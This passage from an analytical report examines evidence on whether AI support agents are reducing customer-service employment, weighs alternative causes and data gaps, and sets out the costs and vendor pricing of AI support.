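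Slok also points to unemployment, which fell from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines between 2021 and July 2026, and from around 7% to 6% in India. He argues that if AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, these two countries would be among the first to show it. But 2021 was a pandemic year, so unemployment would probably have fallen since then anyway. The Philippines also has roughly 50 million workers, so if its outsourcers cut 5% of their staff and none of those people found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points.

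In 2022 IBPAP expected the Philippine outsourcing industry to have 2.5 million jobs by 2028. It now expects 1.85–2.14 million, and the bottom of that range is below the industry's current employment. Its president, Jack Madrid, blamed AI adoption, changes in what buyers want and competition from other countries. A trade association has little reason to exaggerate bad news about its own industry, so the revision is fairly good evidence that Philippine outsourcers expect AI to limit their growth.

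Cavell is more optimistic about employment worldwide. It forecasts 16.8 million contact-centre workers by 2029, and estimates there would be 1.9 million more without automation. On those figures, automation would more than halve the growth in jobs. But this is a forecast, and Revelio's estimates suggest the workforce has already been shrinking for two years.

### American counts

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has also recorded a decline in the number of customer service representatives. The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) reported in April that it had fallen 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 in the latest count. We shouldn't extend this trend back to the bureau's 2022 figure of 2,982,900, which appears to come from a different series that also counts the self-employed.

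A decline of 106,000 is small compared with normal turnover. The magazine estimates that 30–45% of American contact-centre workers leave each year and that employers must fill more than 750,000 vacancies to replace them. Leaving about one in seven of a single year's vacancies unfilled would produce the whole decline.

CMP Research, which studies contact centres, reports a much faster fall. Lewis writes in *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early* that CMP counted 2,595,750 frontline workers in 2025, more than 218,000 fewer than in 2024. That would be a decline of nearly 8% in one year, and would put the workforce below the 2,673,300 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected for 2034. The article appears on the blog of a company that sells voice AI to contact centres.

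The drop of 218,000 may be overstated. Adding it back to the 2025 count gives about 2,814,000 workers in 2024, which is also the starting point implied by the bureau's projection of a 5% decline to 2034. CMP may therefore have subtracted a 2025 count in one series from a 2024 count in another. Comparing CMP's 2025 figure with the 2,753,000 in Contact Center Pipeline gives a decline of about 157,000, or 5.7%, if the two sources count the same people.

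Job advertisements suggest that employers want fewer support workers. *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market*, by the technology research firm Forrester, reports that American customer service postings were roughly 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings for all jobs were above theirs. Support salaries have also stagnated since May 2025, whereas we'd expect them to rise if companies were short of support workers because people no longer wanted the job.

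The table compares the changes in these counts. The last row gives a figure for young American support workers from payroll records.

| Source of the figure | Workers counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio Labs | Call-centre workers worldwide | December 2023 to mid-2026 | −5.3% |
| IBPAP | Philippine contact-centre and business-process workers | 2024 to 2025 | +3.7% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, in Contact Center Pipeline | US customer service representatives | 2023 to the latest count | −3.7% |
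| CMP Research, in Lewis | US frontline customer-contact workers | 2024 to 2025 | −7.7%, possibly from two different series |
| ADP Research | US customer service workers aged 22–25 at a sample of firms | November 2022 to July 2025 | Nearly −11% |

### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose client firms employ over 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and divide them into five groups. Customer service representatives are the second-largest occupation in the most exposed group.

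Employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10% in the other three. That leaves 89 young workers in the exposed occupations for every 100 at the start, compared with 110 in the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe young workers' employment in the exposed occupations as 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

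Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign that AI is displacing workers across the economy. Total employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

Employment in customer service follows the same pattern by age. In July 2025, employment of support workers aged 22–25 was nearly 11% below its November 2022 peak, according to ADP Research. It was mostly flat for those aged 26–30 and higher for older workers. By October 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the results every month, reported noticeable declines in the two youngest age groups and growth in the others. The decline may be spreading to people in their late twenties, although the dashboard's sample of firms changes slightly each month.

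Even a large fall in the number of young support workers may have little effect on the total. People aged 22–25 made up 7.4% of all employees in the dashboard's sample in November 2022. If they made up a similar share of support workers, an 11% fall in their number would remove less than 1% of support jobs, and growth among older workers could easily offset it. Support workers are probably younger than average, so the effect could be somewhat larger.

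The gap comes from hiring, which companies have cut back more for young workers in exposed occupations than for young workers elsewhere. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers in exposed occupations leave their employers has fallen at least as much as the rate for other young workers. Similarly, Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, find that fewer young workers without a degree entered exposed occupations, and that those already in them were no more likely to leave.

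A hiring slowdown shrinks the youngest age group almost automatically, because people leave it when they turn 26 and new hires have to replace them. Workers who stay in their jobs after turning 26 add to the next age group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate at which workers aged out of each group hadn't changed much, so ageing doesn't explain the gap between occupations. But some older support workers may just be staying longer, so their growing number doesn't necessarily mean that employers have started to prefer experienced people.

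AI assistants help beginners most, so they might lead companies to hire more beginners. AI support agents could have the opposite effect, because they handle the easy contacts that beginners used to learn from.

Data on how people use AI give some support to this explanation. The Anthropic Economic Index separates requests in which people hand a whole task to Anthropic's Claude models from those in which they work on it with the model. In the releases from September 2025 to April 2026, which include use through software that companies build on Claude, customer service ranks among the occupations where people hand over tasks the most. Across all occupations, employment of young workers fell most where people handed over the most tasks, and showed no consistent decline where people mostly worked with the model.

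### Doubts about the 19% gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole 19% gap. They call their results descriptive and discuss several problems with them.

The largest doubt concerns education. Occupations exposed to AI employ more graduates, and young graduates may be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Without adjustment, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halves to 9 points. But this adjustment could also remove part of AI's effect, since language models are good at the written knowledge that universities teach.

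Education is probably a smaller problem for customer service because the work doesn't usually require a degree. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment of young workers still fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed. In these occupations, the gap also extended to workers as old as 30, which fits the recent decline among support workers aged 26–30.

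Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, employment of young workers grew faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, and this advantage peaked around mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 percentage points. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 took the most exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic position relative to the least exposed, and nearly all of that drop came after November 2022. The end of the pandemic boom alone would not explain why the decline continued for more than three years after that.

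The firms in the sample are also unusual. They tend to be large, and the main sample includes only those that used ADP throughout the period. Their total employment grew by 6.3%, twice the national rate. If new companies are hiring the young support workers that these firms no longer want, the main sample leaves those jobs out.

National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed in the ADP sample, but only about 2 points behind in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a gap that could be due to chance. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, of 23 and 21 points. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration. Support workers are employed in nearly every industry, so we can't tell which comparison describes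 them better.

### Checks from the Census Bureau and Denmark

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, also finds a decline in young people's employment, using linked records of employers and their workers. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of 22–24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustment, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. As in the ADP records, the main cause was a drop in hiring. By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but only relative to a smaller young workforce.

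Tucker's study avoids relying on one payroll company's clients, but it classifies workers by industry instead of occupation, so a bank's support workers are in the same category as its tellers and analysts. We can use it to check the general decline in young people's employment, but not the figures for customer service.

The timing of Tucker's result counts against the view that AI caused the decline. Hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT came out, when hardly any company had software that could take over customer inquiries from support workers. Klarna, an early adopter, introduced its assistant more than a year later. Some employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, but many are unlikely to have done so within weeks. Tucker also finds some evidence that employment and hiring trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

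Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) find the same pattern by age in Danish records as in the American payroll data, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). But the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were the main cause, we'd expect larger declines at firms that promoted it.

However, whether a firm encourages its staff to use AI is a poor measure of whether it uses AI to handle customer support. An employer can urge office staff to use ChatGPT without changing its phone support, or install an AI support agent without encouraging staff to use chatbots. A firm's use of AI may also affect jobs at other firms, such as an outsourcer that loses a contract because its client has bought AI.

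By contrast, the Stanford lab reports that an American study, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026), found a sharp fall in junior employment at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. This comparison has its own weakness, because firms that adopt AI differ from other firms in many ways. A company under pressure to cut costs, for example, might both buy AI and stop hiring juniors.

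The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two national studies, one from Denmark and one from the United States, that found no clear link between AI and total employment. But there are too few support workers to affect total employment much.

### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and offshoring

None of these sources records which employers use AI to answer customers and how their support teams changed afterwards. ADP's data can't show this either, because the firms in it are anonymous. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead compared states by how much their residents use Claude. In the states with the heaviest use, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19%, and the decline was smallest in the states with the lightest use. This is consistent with AI being responsible, but states that use a lot of AI also have different industries.

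Higher interest rates are a possible cause because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. They probably explain only a minor part of the decline. Occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other occupations, such as those in construction, and adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes the gap among young workers. However, the available estimates of sensitivity predate 2020 and mostly reflect effects on companies that make goods. Tucker estimates that interest-rate changes could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment through mid-2025.

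The end of pandemic hiring fits the early part of the decline better than the later part. In their February note *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) adjusted for changes in each firm's overall employment and found that the decline in jobs exposed to AI became statistically clear only in 2024. They attribute at least some of the earlier fall to causes other than AI. In their August revision, they report that the adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to how they analyse the data, so the 2024 date is uncertain.

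Still, several records point to a change around the end of 2023. Revelio's count of call-centre workers peaked in December of that year. In the ADP data, employment of young workers in highly exposed jobs has been lower than a year earlier in every month since October 2023. The decline was 4.3% in June 2026, according to ADP Research, and 3% in July, according to Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*. Companies were beginning to introduce AI support agents around the end of 2023, so AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline than of the immediate drop that Tucker found.

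Remote work may also have made companies less willing to hire beginners, who are harder to train from a distance. According to the Stanford lab, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with ADP data, AI exposure still predicted a decline.

Offshoring is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out for American support workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap among young workers in jobs that people can't do remotely, which suggests that moving work elsewhere isn't the only cause across the economy. But support is easy to do from another country, so this finding is weak evidence about support jobs.

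The Philippine figures give a rough idea of how much of the American decline offshoring could explain. About two-thirds of the industry's buyers are North American, so perhaps 40,000 of the 60,000 jobs added in 2025 serve them, though many of those are in accounting or other work outside customer support. Offshoring to the Philippines could therefore account for a noticeable part of the American decline of 106,000 jobs, but probably not most of it. Companies may also have moved support to other countries, such as India or Colombia. AI can encourage offshoring if it helps a new worker in Manila perform as well as an experienced one in Ohio.

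## What data would show whether the cuts are a trend

Support cuts amount to a trend if support employment falls, across many companies and countries, by more than it would have without AI. Support employment here includes outsourcers' staff, and it can fall through attrition as well as layoffs. If worldwide call-centre employment would have fallen by 5% anyway, its recent decline isn't evidence of a trend. If it would have grown by 8% but grew by only 3%, AI has reduced employment even though the total rose.

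Nobody can observe the world without AI, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened and rule out other causes.

### Telling AI apart from other causes

To detect offshoring, we'd need to count the hours of everyone who answers a company's customers, in every country and at every outsourcer. If offshoring is the whole explanation, total hours stay about the same. If AI is replacing workers, total hours fall, and either a smaller share of contacts reach a person or the ones that do take less time to handle.

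Weak demand reduces the number of customer contacts, so a company that loses a tenth of its contacts and a tenth of its support workers has probably just lost business. If it cuts a tenth of its workers while contacts hold steady, something other than weak demand must explain the cut. The age of the affected workers can't show whether weak demand or AI is responsible. Meng and Chen (2026) note in *How Much Labour Displacement* that young workers in exposed occupations lost ground in a similar way around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before companies had language models.

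If the end of pandemic hiring is causing the cuts, the companies that hired most in 2020 and 2021 should shrink most, whether or not they use AI, and they should stop shrinking once they return to their earlier number of staff per customer contact. The starting date of the comparison also matters a lot. Irwin and Brown report that in industries where AI use is widespread, the share of job advertisements for entry-level work was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed across the broader economy. That average includes the hiring boom, so a comparison with 2019 would be more informative.

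Self-service websites also reduce the need for support workers, and many don't use a language model. If a shop adds a page where customers can track a parcel, contacts per order should fall from the date the page appeared. The share of remaining contacts that reach a person should stay the same or rise, because the page answers some of the easy questions. With an AI support agent, customers still make contact, but fewer of them reach a person.

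Companies can also change job titles. A support worker who becomes a "customer success specialist" disappears from a count of customer service representatives while doing much the same work. To detect this, researchers would have to follow individual workers and compare their tasks before and after the change.

A job's tasks can also change while its title stays the same. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to list the tasks in about 9.4 million American job advertisements and judge which of them AI could speed up. From the third quarter of 2023, the advertised work became less exposed to AI. Employers' shift towards other kinds of jobs explained 52% of the decline, and changes to tasks within the same kinds of jobs explained 39%. The rest came from the two happening together. Studies that give each occupation a fixed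 exposure score miss those changes in tasks.

### Why "no clear effect" rules out so little

Several studies of American employment have found no clear effect of AI. How much we can learn from them depends on their statistical power, which is the chance that a study would detect an effect of a given size if it existed. A study with little power to detect small effects could miss a small but real change in employment.

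Meng and Chen calculate how large an effect such studies could have missed, starting from surveys of how people use AI at work. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed American adults spent 4.1–6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4–2.2% of their hours. Over the dates of Meng and Chen's main comparison, the reported time saved was 0.36 of the time spent using AI, or about 22 minutes per hour of use.

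In the full-conversion benchmark, employers turn all of the saved time into job losses. Employment in an occupation would then fall by about 0.36% for every 1% of working time that its workers spend using AI.

Meng and Chen then re-estimated two earlier comparisons of occupations more and less exposed to AI. One follows the approach of the Budget Lab at Yale University, and the other follows that of the economist Bharat Chandar. Both re-estimates use the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate. In the table, a positive gap means employment did better in the more exposed occupations.

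| Comparison | Period | Employment gap (95% range) | Largest response the data allow | Full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab | Early 2022 to early 2026 | +1.3% (−4.9% to +7.9%) | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Chandar | Late 2022 to early 2025 | +0.6% (−4.8% to +6.5%) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Neither comparison can rule out full conversion, in which employers cut jobs to match all the time AI saves, because the largest job loss within each margin of error is greater than the loss full conversion would cause. In the Budget Lab comparison, full conversion would have left the more exposed occupations roughly 4.5% behind the others, and the margin of error extends to 4.9% behind. That range also includes no job losses and even job growth. So "no clear effect" here means that the data can't distinguish between full conversion and no job cuts at all.

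Getting enough precision from this kind of comparison would be hard. In a third comparison, across 686 occupations, Meng and Chen calculate that the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, would have to shrink by 51–64% to rule out full conversion. Precision normally improves with the square root of the number of observations, so this would take roughly four to eight times as many occupations, which is more than there are to compare.

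The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The time people spend using AI is proportional to their occupation's exposure score.
- An extra 1% of working time spent using AI has the same proportional effect on employment in every occupation.
- The people in the surveys of AI use resemble those in the employment data.
- The mix of occupations in each group stays the same, and workers who lose their jobs don't move into the less exposed occupations.
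- Nothing else was pushing employment in the two groups apart.

The first assumption could change the result. If AI use rises with exposure over 10% more steeply than Meng and Chen assume, the Budget Lab comparison would rule out full conversion. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, the available data show AI use rising only about a quarter as steeply as they assume, which would make full conversion even harder to rule out. But these data don't show how AI use varies among the detailed occupations within each group.

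Meng and Chen also made several choices after seeing the results, and the Budget Lab bound is close enough to the benchmark for small choices to matter. When they removed the trend from 2015 to 2019 and used 499 random draws to estimate the uncertainty, full conversion appeared to be ruled out. With nearly two million draws, the upper bound was 0.38 and the range included the benchmark again.

The benchmark counts the time that surveyed workers say they save by using AI themselves. When an AI support agent closes a contact without a worker, the saving probably isn't counted. Job losses in customer support could therefore be larger than full conversion implies.

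### The missing records

Researchers would need five kinds of records that they can't currently combine:

1. The date when each company's AI support agent began answering customers, linked to the company's payroll. Liya Palagashvili, a labour-policy researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, asked senators for something similar in July 2026, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). She wants to link companies' survey answers about AI to their hiring and wages, and to add occupations to the wage records that employers already file. For customer support, the survey would have to ask specifically about AI that answers customers.
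2. Hires, quits, layoffs and internal transfers, counted separately for support jobs. These would separate attrition from layoffs and show, for example, how many of Salesforce's missing support workers moved to other teams.
3. Outsourced workers' hours, listed by the client they serve. Some workers answer customers for several companies, so a count of people would include them more than once. Outsourcers that bill by the hour should already have these records.
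4. The number of contacts, the share that reach a person, and their handling time. The share reaching a person is easier to compare than sellers' resolution rates. Repeat contacts would help to show whether customers got an answer or gave up.
5. Hours of AI use by occupation, which Meng and Chen ask for. For support, researchers would also need the number of contacts that software closes without a worker.

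Companies already hold most of this information, but it is spread among payroll departments, outsourcers and support-software sellers. Few companies would want to publish it, since a rival could use it to work out their costs. A statistics agency could link the records and publish only averages.

### A study that would use them

The study would compare companies that introduced an AI support agent early with similar companies that introduced one later. Companies that never adopt AI would make a worse comparison group because they may have unusual customers or be in financial trouble. Later adopters have at least shown that the software suits them.

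Suppose 500 companies introduce an AI support agent in 2027 and 500 others do so in 2029. Researchers match the two groups by industry, country, size and how much they hired during the pandemic. For each company, they add up the hours of all its support workers, including outsourced ones, and set its 2026 total to 100.

| Companies | Support hours in 2026 | Support hours in 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
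| Adopted in 2027 | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Adopted in 2029 | 100 | 92 | −8 |

The early adopters' hours fell by 20, while the later adopters' hours fell by 8 before they had the software. Weak demand or better websites may have caused the later adopters' decline, and would probably have affected the early adopters too. Subtracting 8 from 20 gives an estimated AI effect of 12. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

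The method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI. Researchers can partly check this by looking at the years before 2027. If the early adopters were already shrinking faster, they may have bought the software as part of a plan to cut costs, and researchers would wrongly attribute all of the plan's effects to AI. A company might also stop hiring after it orders the software but before the software answers its first customer, so researchers should record both dates.

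A support-software seller with more new customers than its engineers can serve at once could make the comparison much stronger by drawing lots to decide who gets the software first. The start date would then not depend on a company's plans for its staff.

The study also needs enough companies. Suppose the change in support hours varies between similar companies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, meaning about two-thirds are within 20 points of the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, researchers would need about 63 companies in each group. They would need about 250 per group for a 5-point effect and about 510 for a 3.5-point effect, which is roughly the average cut implied by Gartner's 2026 survey. A study of 30 well-known companies could easily miss an effect that removed tens of thousands of jobs.

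Comparisons between workplaces can be more informative than comparisons between occupations. Meng and Chen use the Danish result on workplaces that encourage AI use to estimate that job losses amounted to at most roughly a third of the time AI saved. That would rule out the possibility that all the time saved in Denmark turned into job losses, but only if young workers alone lost jobs and people who used AI only because their workplace encouraged it saved as much time as other users.

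The evidence for a trend would be strong if support hours fell at early adopters soon after they introduced the software, compared with later adopters. The drop should be largest where the share of contacts reaching a person fell most, and later adopters should show a similar drop when they introduce the software. The pattern would also have to appear in several industries and countries and last at least two years, because Klarna took more than a year to start hiring people again.

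Several results would count against a trend. Early adopters might lose support hours at home while their outsourcers add as many abroad. The gap might have opened before the companies ordered the software, or it might close as they rehire. A few companies might make very large cuts while the rest make none, which would lower the average without showing a general change. A finding of no gap would count against a trend only if the margin of error is narrow enough to rule out a meaningful loss, say 5% of support hours. Researchers should choose that threshold before they see the results.

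Even a large study would miss some effects. If early adopters win customers from their rivals, the difference in employment between the two groups won't show the total job loss, so researchers would also need to check employment across whole industries. New companies are also hard to account for. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's payroll dashboard has this problem because it follows a fixed set of 25,000 firms. A company that has used AI to answer customers since it started may never hire a support team, and no before-and-after comparison can include it. Researchers could instead compare its staffing with that of similar companies that started ten years earlier.

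### What governments collect so far

American governments have mostly taken a simpler approach and asked employers whether AI caused their layoffs. Several states now ask about AI in the notices that employers must file before a mass layoff, known as WARN notices after the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act.

| Measure | Status | What employers must report, or would have to |
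|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | In force since March 2025 | Whether automation contributed, and which technology |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technology |
| California SB 951 | Became law in September 2026 | The jobs and tasks that AI replaces, and the type of AI |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed the legislature; unsigned in early September 2026 | Jobs lost and created, hours cut, and positions left unfilled because of AI |
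| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Bill in Congress | AI-related layoffs |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Bill in Congress | Whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff |

New York requires employers filing layoff notices to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then to say whether the technology was AI, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*. In just over a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, the National Law Review reports.

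Employers seem more willing to blame AI in public than in their notices to the state. They blamed AI for 4.5% of the American job cuts that Challenger counted in 2025. As a rough comparison, if the same share of New York's notices had named AI, about seven of the 160 companies would have ticked the box. Some companies may exaggerate AI's role to impress investors and give the state a more careful answer. Others may leave the box blank because, without clear guidance, they don't know what counts. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, makes this last point in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

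California's notices will be much more detailed. Employers must report the number, occupation and location of the jobs they are cutting because of AI, and the tasks AI will take over, according to the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The state will publish a summary every quarter. If employers answer accurately, these notices could provide an official count of support workers laid off because of AI, which neither Challenger nor Goldman Sachs can give. Giella writes that the law takes effect in July 2027, but the text sets no start date, and California laws without one usually take effect on the following 1 January.

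The California law will still miss much of the change in customer support. It applies only to workplaces that have had at least 75 employees within the past year. Layoffs there require notice if they affect 50 or more people within 30 days, or if the employer is closing or moving the workplace. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the new law leaves these thresholds unchanged. Commonwealth Bank's cut of 45 call-centre jobs would have been too small to require notice, and shrinking a team through attrition doesn't require notice, however many jobs go.

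An earlier draft of the law would have covered some of that loss. According to the California Assembly, it would have required employers to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI. The final law only orders a report on AI and hiring by January 2028, which may recommend requiring such notices.

New York's AI Labor Information Act would cover unfilled positions, which none of the layoff notices do. Public companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would report every year, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Late reports could cost up to $500 a day, though a company that files within 90 days of a warning might pay less or nothing, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul had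 not signed the bill by early September, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) appeared.

Even if Hochul signs the bill, the public report wouldn't show support workers separately, because it would divide the results by sector, region and company size but not by occupation. Employers would also have to decide which positions they had left unfilled because of AI. One critic quoted by the National Law Review suggests that the state work with AI labs instead of relying mainly on employers' reports. Labs could show how heavily companies use their models, but they don't know how many people those companies employ.

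The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026, Giella reports. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper, is closer to what researchers need. According to Roll Call, it would add questions about AI to federal surveys, track how workers move between jobs that AI affects, and encourage companies to share data on when and how they adopt AI. Because sharing would be voluntary, the companies that take part may not be typical.

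Congress has been slow to act on AI bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

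## What AI support costs and how much its buyers save

A company that lets AI answer its customers spends less on people but takes on new costs:

net saving = wages avoided − AI charges − set-up, supervision and error costs

Wages avoided include any outsourcing fees the buyer no longer pays. They count only if the buyer spends less on people, whether by cutting jobs, leaving vacancies unfilled or buying fewer outsourced hours. AI charges are what the buyer pays the support-software seller. The remaining costs include connecting the software to the buyer's systems, paying staff to check its answers, and helping customers whose problems the software failed to solve.

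### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose AI resolves 500,000 contacts a year that would each cost $5 in wages if people handled them. The seller charges $1 per resolution and pays 10 cents of that to the model developer. The buyer avoids $2.5 million in wages and pays $500,000 for the AI, so it saves $2 million before other costs. The model developer's revenue is $50,000, or 2 cents per dollar of wages avoided.

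If the buyer was already using offshore workers at $2.50 a contact, it avoids only $1.25 million in wages and saves $750,000 before other costs. The developer still receives $50,000, or 4 cents per dollar of wages avoided. If the price of AI then rises to $3 a contact, the buyer loses $250,000 before other costs.

Suppose those other costs are $400,000 a year for set-up and supervision, plus the cost of handling the one customer in ten who contacts the company again and reaches a person. These 50,000 repeat contacts cost $250,000 if the workers are in-house and $125,000 if they are offshore.

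| Cost of a contact by hand | AI price | Wages avoided | AI charges | Other costs | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $1 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $650,000 | $1,350,000 |
| $2.50 | $1 | $1,250,000 | $500,000 | $525,000 | $225,000 |
| $2.50 | $3 | $1,250,000 | $1,500,000 | $525,000 | −$775,000 |

In this example, offshore labour costs half as much as in-house labour, but the offshore buyer's net saving is only a sixth of the in-house buyer's. A smaller offshore buyer could easily lose money. With 50,000 contacts instead of 500,000, it would have $62,500 left after paying for the AI and the repeat contacts, and that might not be enough to pay one specialist to run the software.

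Buyers can also overestimate their wage savings if they value each contact AI resolves at the cost of an average contact. In the earlier staffing example, the average contact took 10 minutes, but the ones AI resolved would have taken an agent only 6. If an average contact costs $5, those shorter contacts cost about $3 each, so a buyer that valued 500,000 of them at $5 would overstate its saving by about $1 million.

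### What a person costs per contact

The table gives a rough estimate of real labour costs, based on the earlier figures for pay and outsourcing revenue. It assumes that each agent works 1,200 productive hours a year, as in the staffing example, and handles one contact at a time.

| Handling time | Philippine outsourcer, at $20,100 per worker a year | US worker, at median pay of $39,680 |
|---|---|---|
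| 6 minutes | $1.68 | $3.31 |
| 10 minutes | $2.79 | $5.51 |
| 14 minutes | $3.91 | $7.72 |

The Philippine figures include the outsourcer's overheads and profit, while the American ones cover only pay, so the real gap is wider. The cost per contact is lower when workers answer several chats at once.

### What sellers charge

Sellers charge by the resolution, the conversation, the action or the worker. These are list prices, and large buyers may pay less.

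| Product | Unit | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Fin, chat and email | Outcome | $0.99 |
| Fin, phone | Outcome | $1.99 |
| Agentforce | Conversation | $2.00 |
| Agentforce | Action | $0.10 |
| Agentforce Help Agent | Resolution | $2.00 |
| HubSpot Customer Agent | Resolved conversation | $0.50 |
| Fin Copilot, which assists workers | Worker per month | $35 |
| Agentforce add-on for employees | User per month | from $125 |

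Fin has charged 99 cents per resolution since it launched in 2023, according to Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*. But a buyer can pay for a resolution that saves its staff no work. Fin counts a resolution if the customer says the answer helped or asks for nothing more within 24 hours. The buyer pays even when a customer leaves in frustration, unless the software detects this and passes the customer to a worker. Fin cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation. If the customer phones instead, the buyer may pay for both the resolution and the call.

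Intercom also charges 99 cents when Fin completes a procedure that the buyer designed to end with a handoff to a worker, such as collecting details for a complaint. If a tenth of the outcomes a buyer is charged for end this way, the buyer pays $1.10 for each contact that Fin handles without a worker. For phone calls, Intercom charges $1.99 if the caller hears at least one answer and the call then ends "for any reason", so a dropped call can count as a resolution.

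Zendesk, which also sells customer-service software, uses a stricter test. It waits 72 hours, then uses a language model to check from the conversation whether the AI solved the problem. The buyer pays only if the conversation passes. This gives buyers some protection against paying for conversations in which the customer gave up, although Zendesk runs the check itself and earns more when conversations pass.

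In May 2026 Zendesk began counting conversations that fail this check as resolved in the rate it reports to buyers, though it still doesn't charge for them. If 50 of 100 conversations pass and another 15 end without the customer asking for more help, the reported rate rises from 50% to 65% with no change in the service. A manager who planned staffing from the higher rate could cut too many jobs.

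Salesforce's price for the same task can differ tenfold between pricing plans. In an example from its *Agentforce Pricing*, answering a customer who asks where an order is takes two actions, confirming the customer's identity and looking up the order. This costs 20 cents when Salesforce charges per action and $2 under the conversation plan. Voice actions cost more, so a phone call to change a reservation, which takes four actions, costs 60 cents. These examples exclude some other charges, such as those for Salesforce's data service.

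Salesforce (2025) introduced per-action pricing in May 2025. In July 2026 it launched Help Agent, a ready-made AI support agent that costs $2 per resolution, with no charge if the customer asks for a person or leaves unhappy. On Salesforce's help site, Agentforce has resolved 70% of 4.3 million enquiries. At that resolution rate, a buyer paying $2 per conversation spends $2.86 per resolution, so Help Agent is about 30% cheaper.

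In April 2026 HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, cut its price much further, from $1 per conversation to 50 cents per resolved conversation. Its software resolves 65% of conversations, so the old price worked out at about $1.54 per resolution, three times the new price.

Agentforce costs $2 per resolution, more than the estimated $1.68 for a Philippine outsourcer to handle a six-minute contact. Fin and HubSpot cost less, but Fin is only 69 cents cheaper than the outsourcer, and that saving must also cover set-up, supervision and errors. An American company with in-house workers could save much more with any of these products.

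Charging by outcome also leaves open who decides what counts as an outcome. In *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*, Constellation Research expects buyers and sellers to haggle over definitions and asks who will audit the results. A buyer can do some of the auditing itself by checking how many of the customers whose outcomes it paid for contacted it again through any channel.

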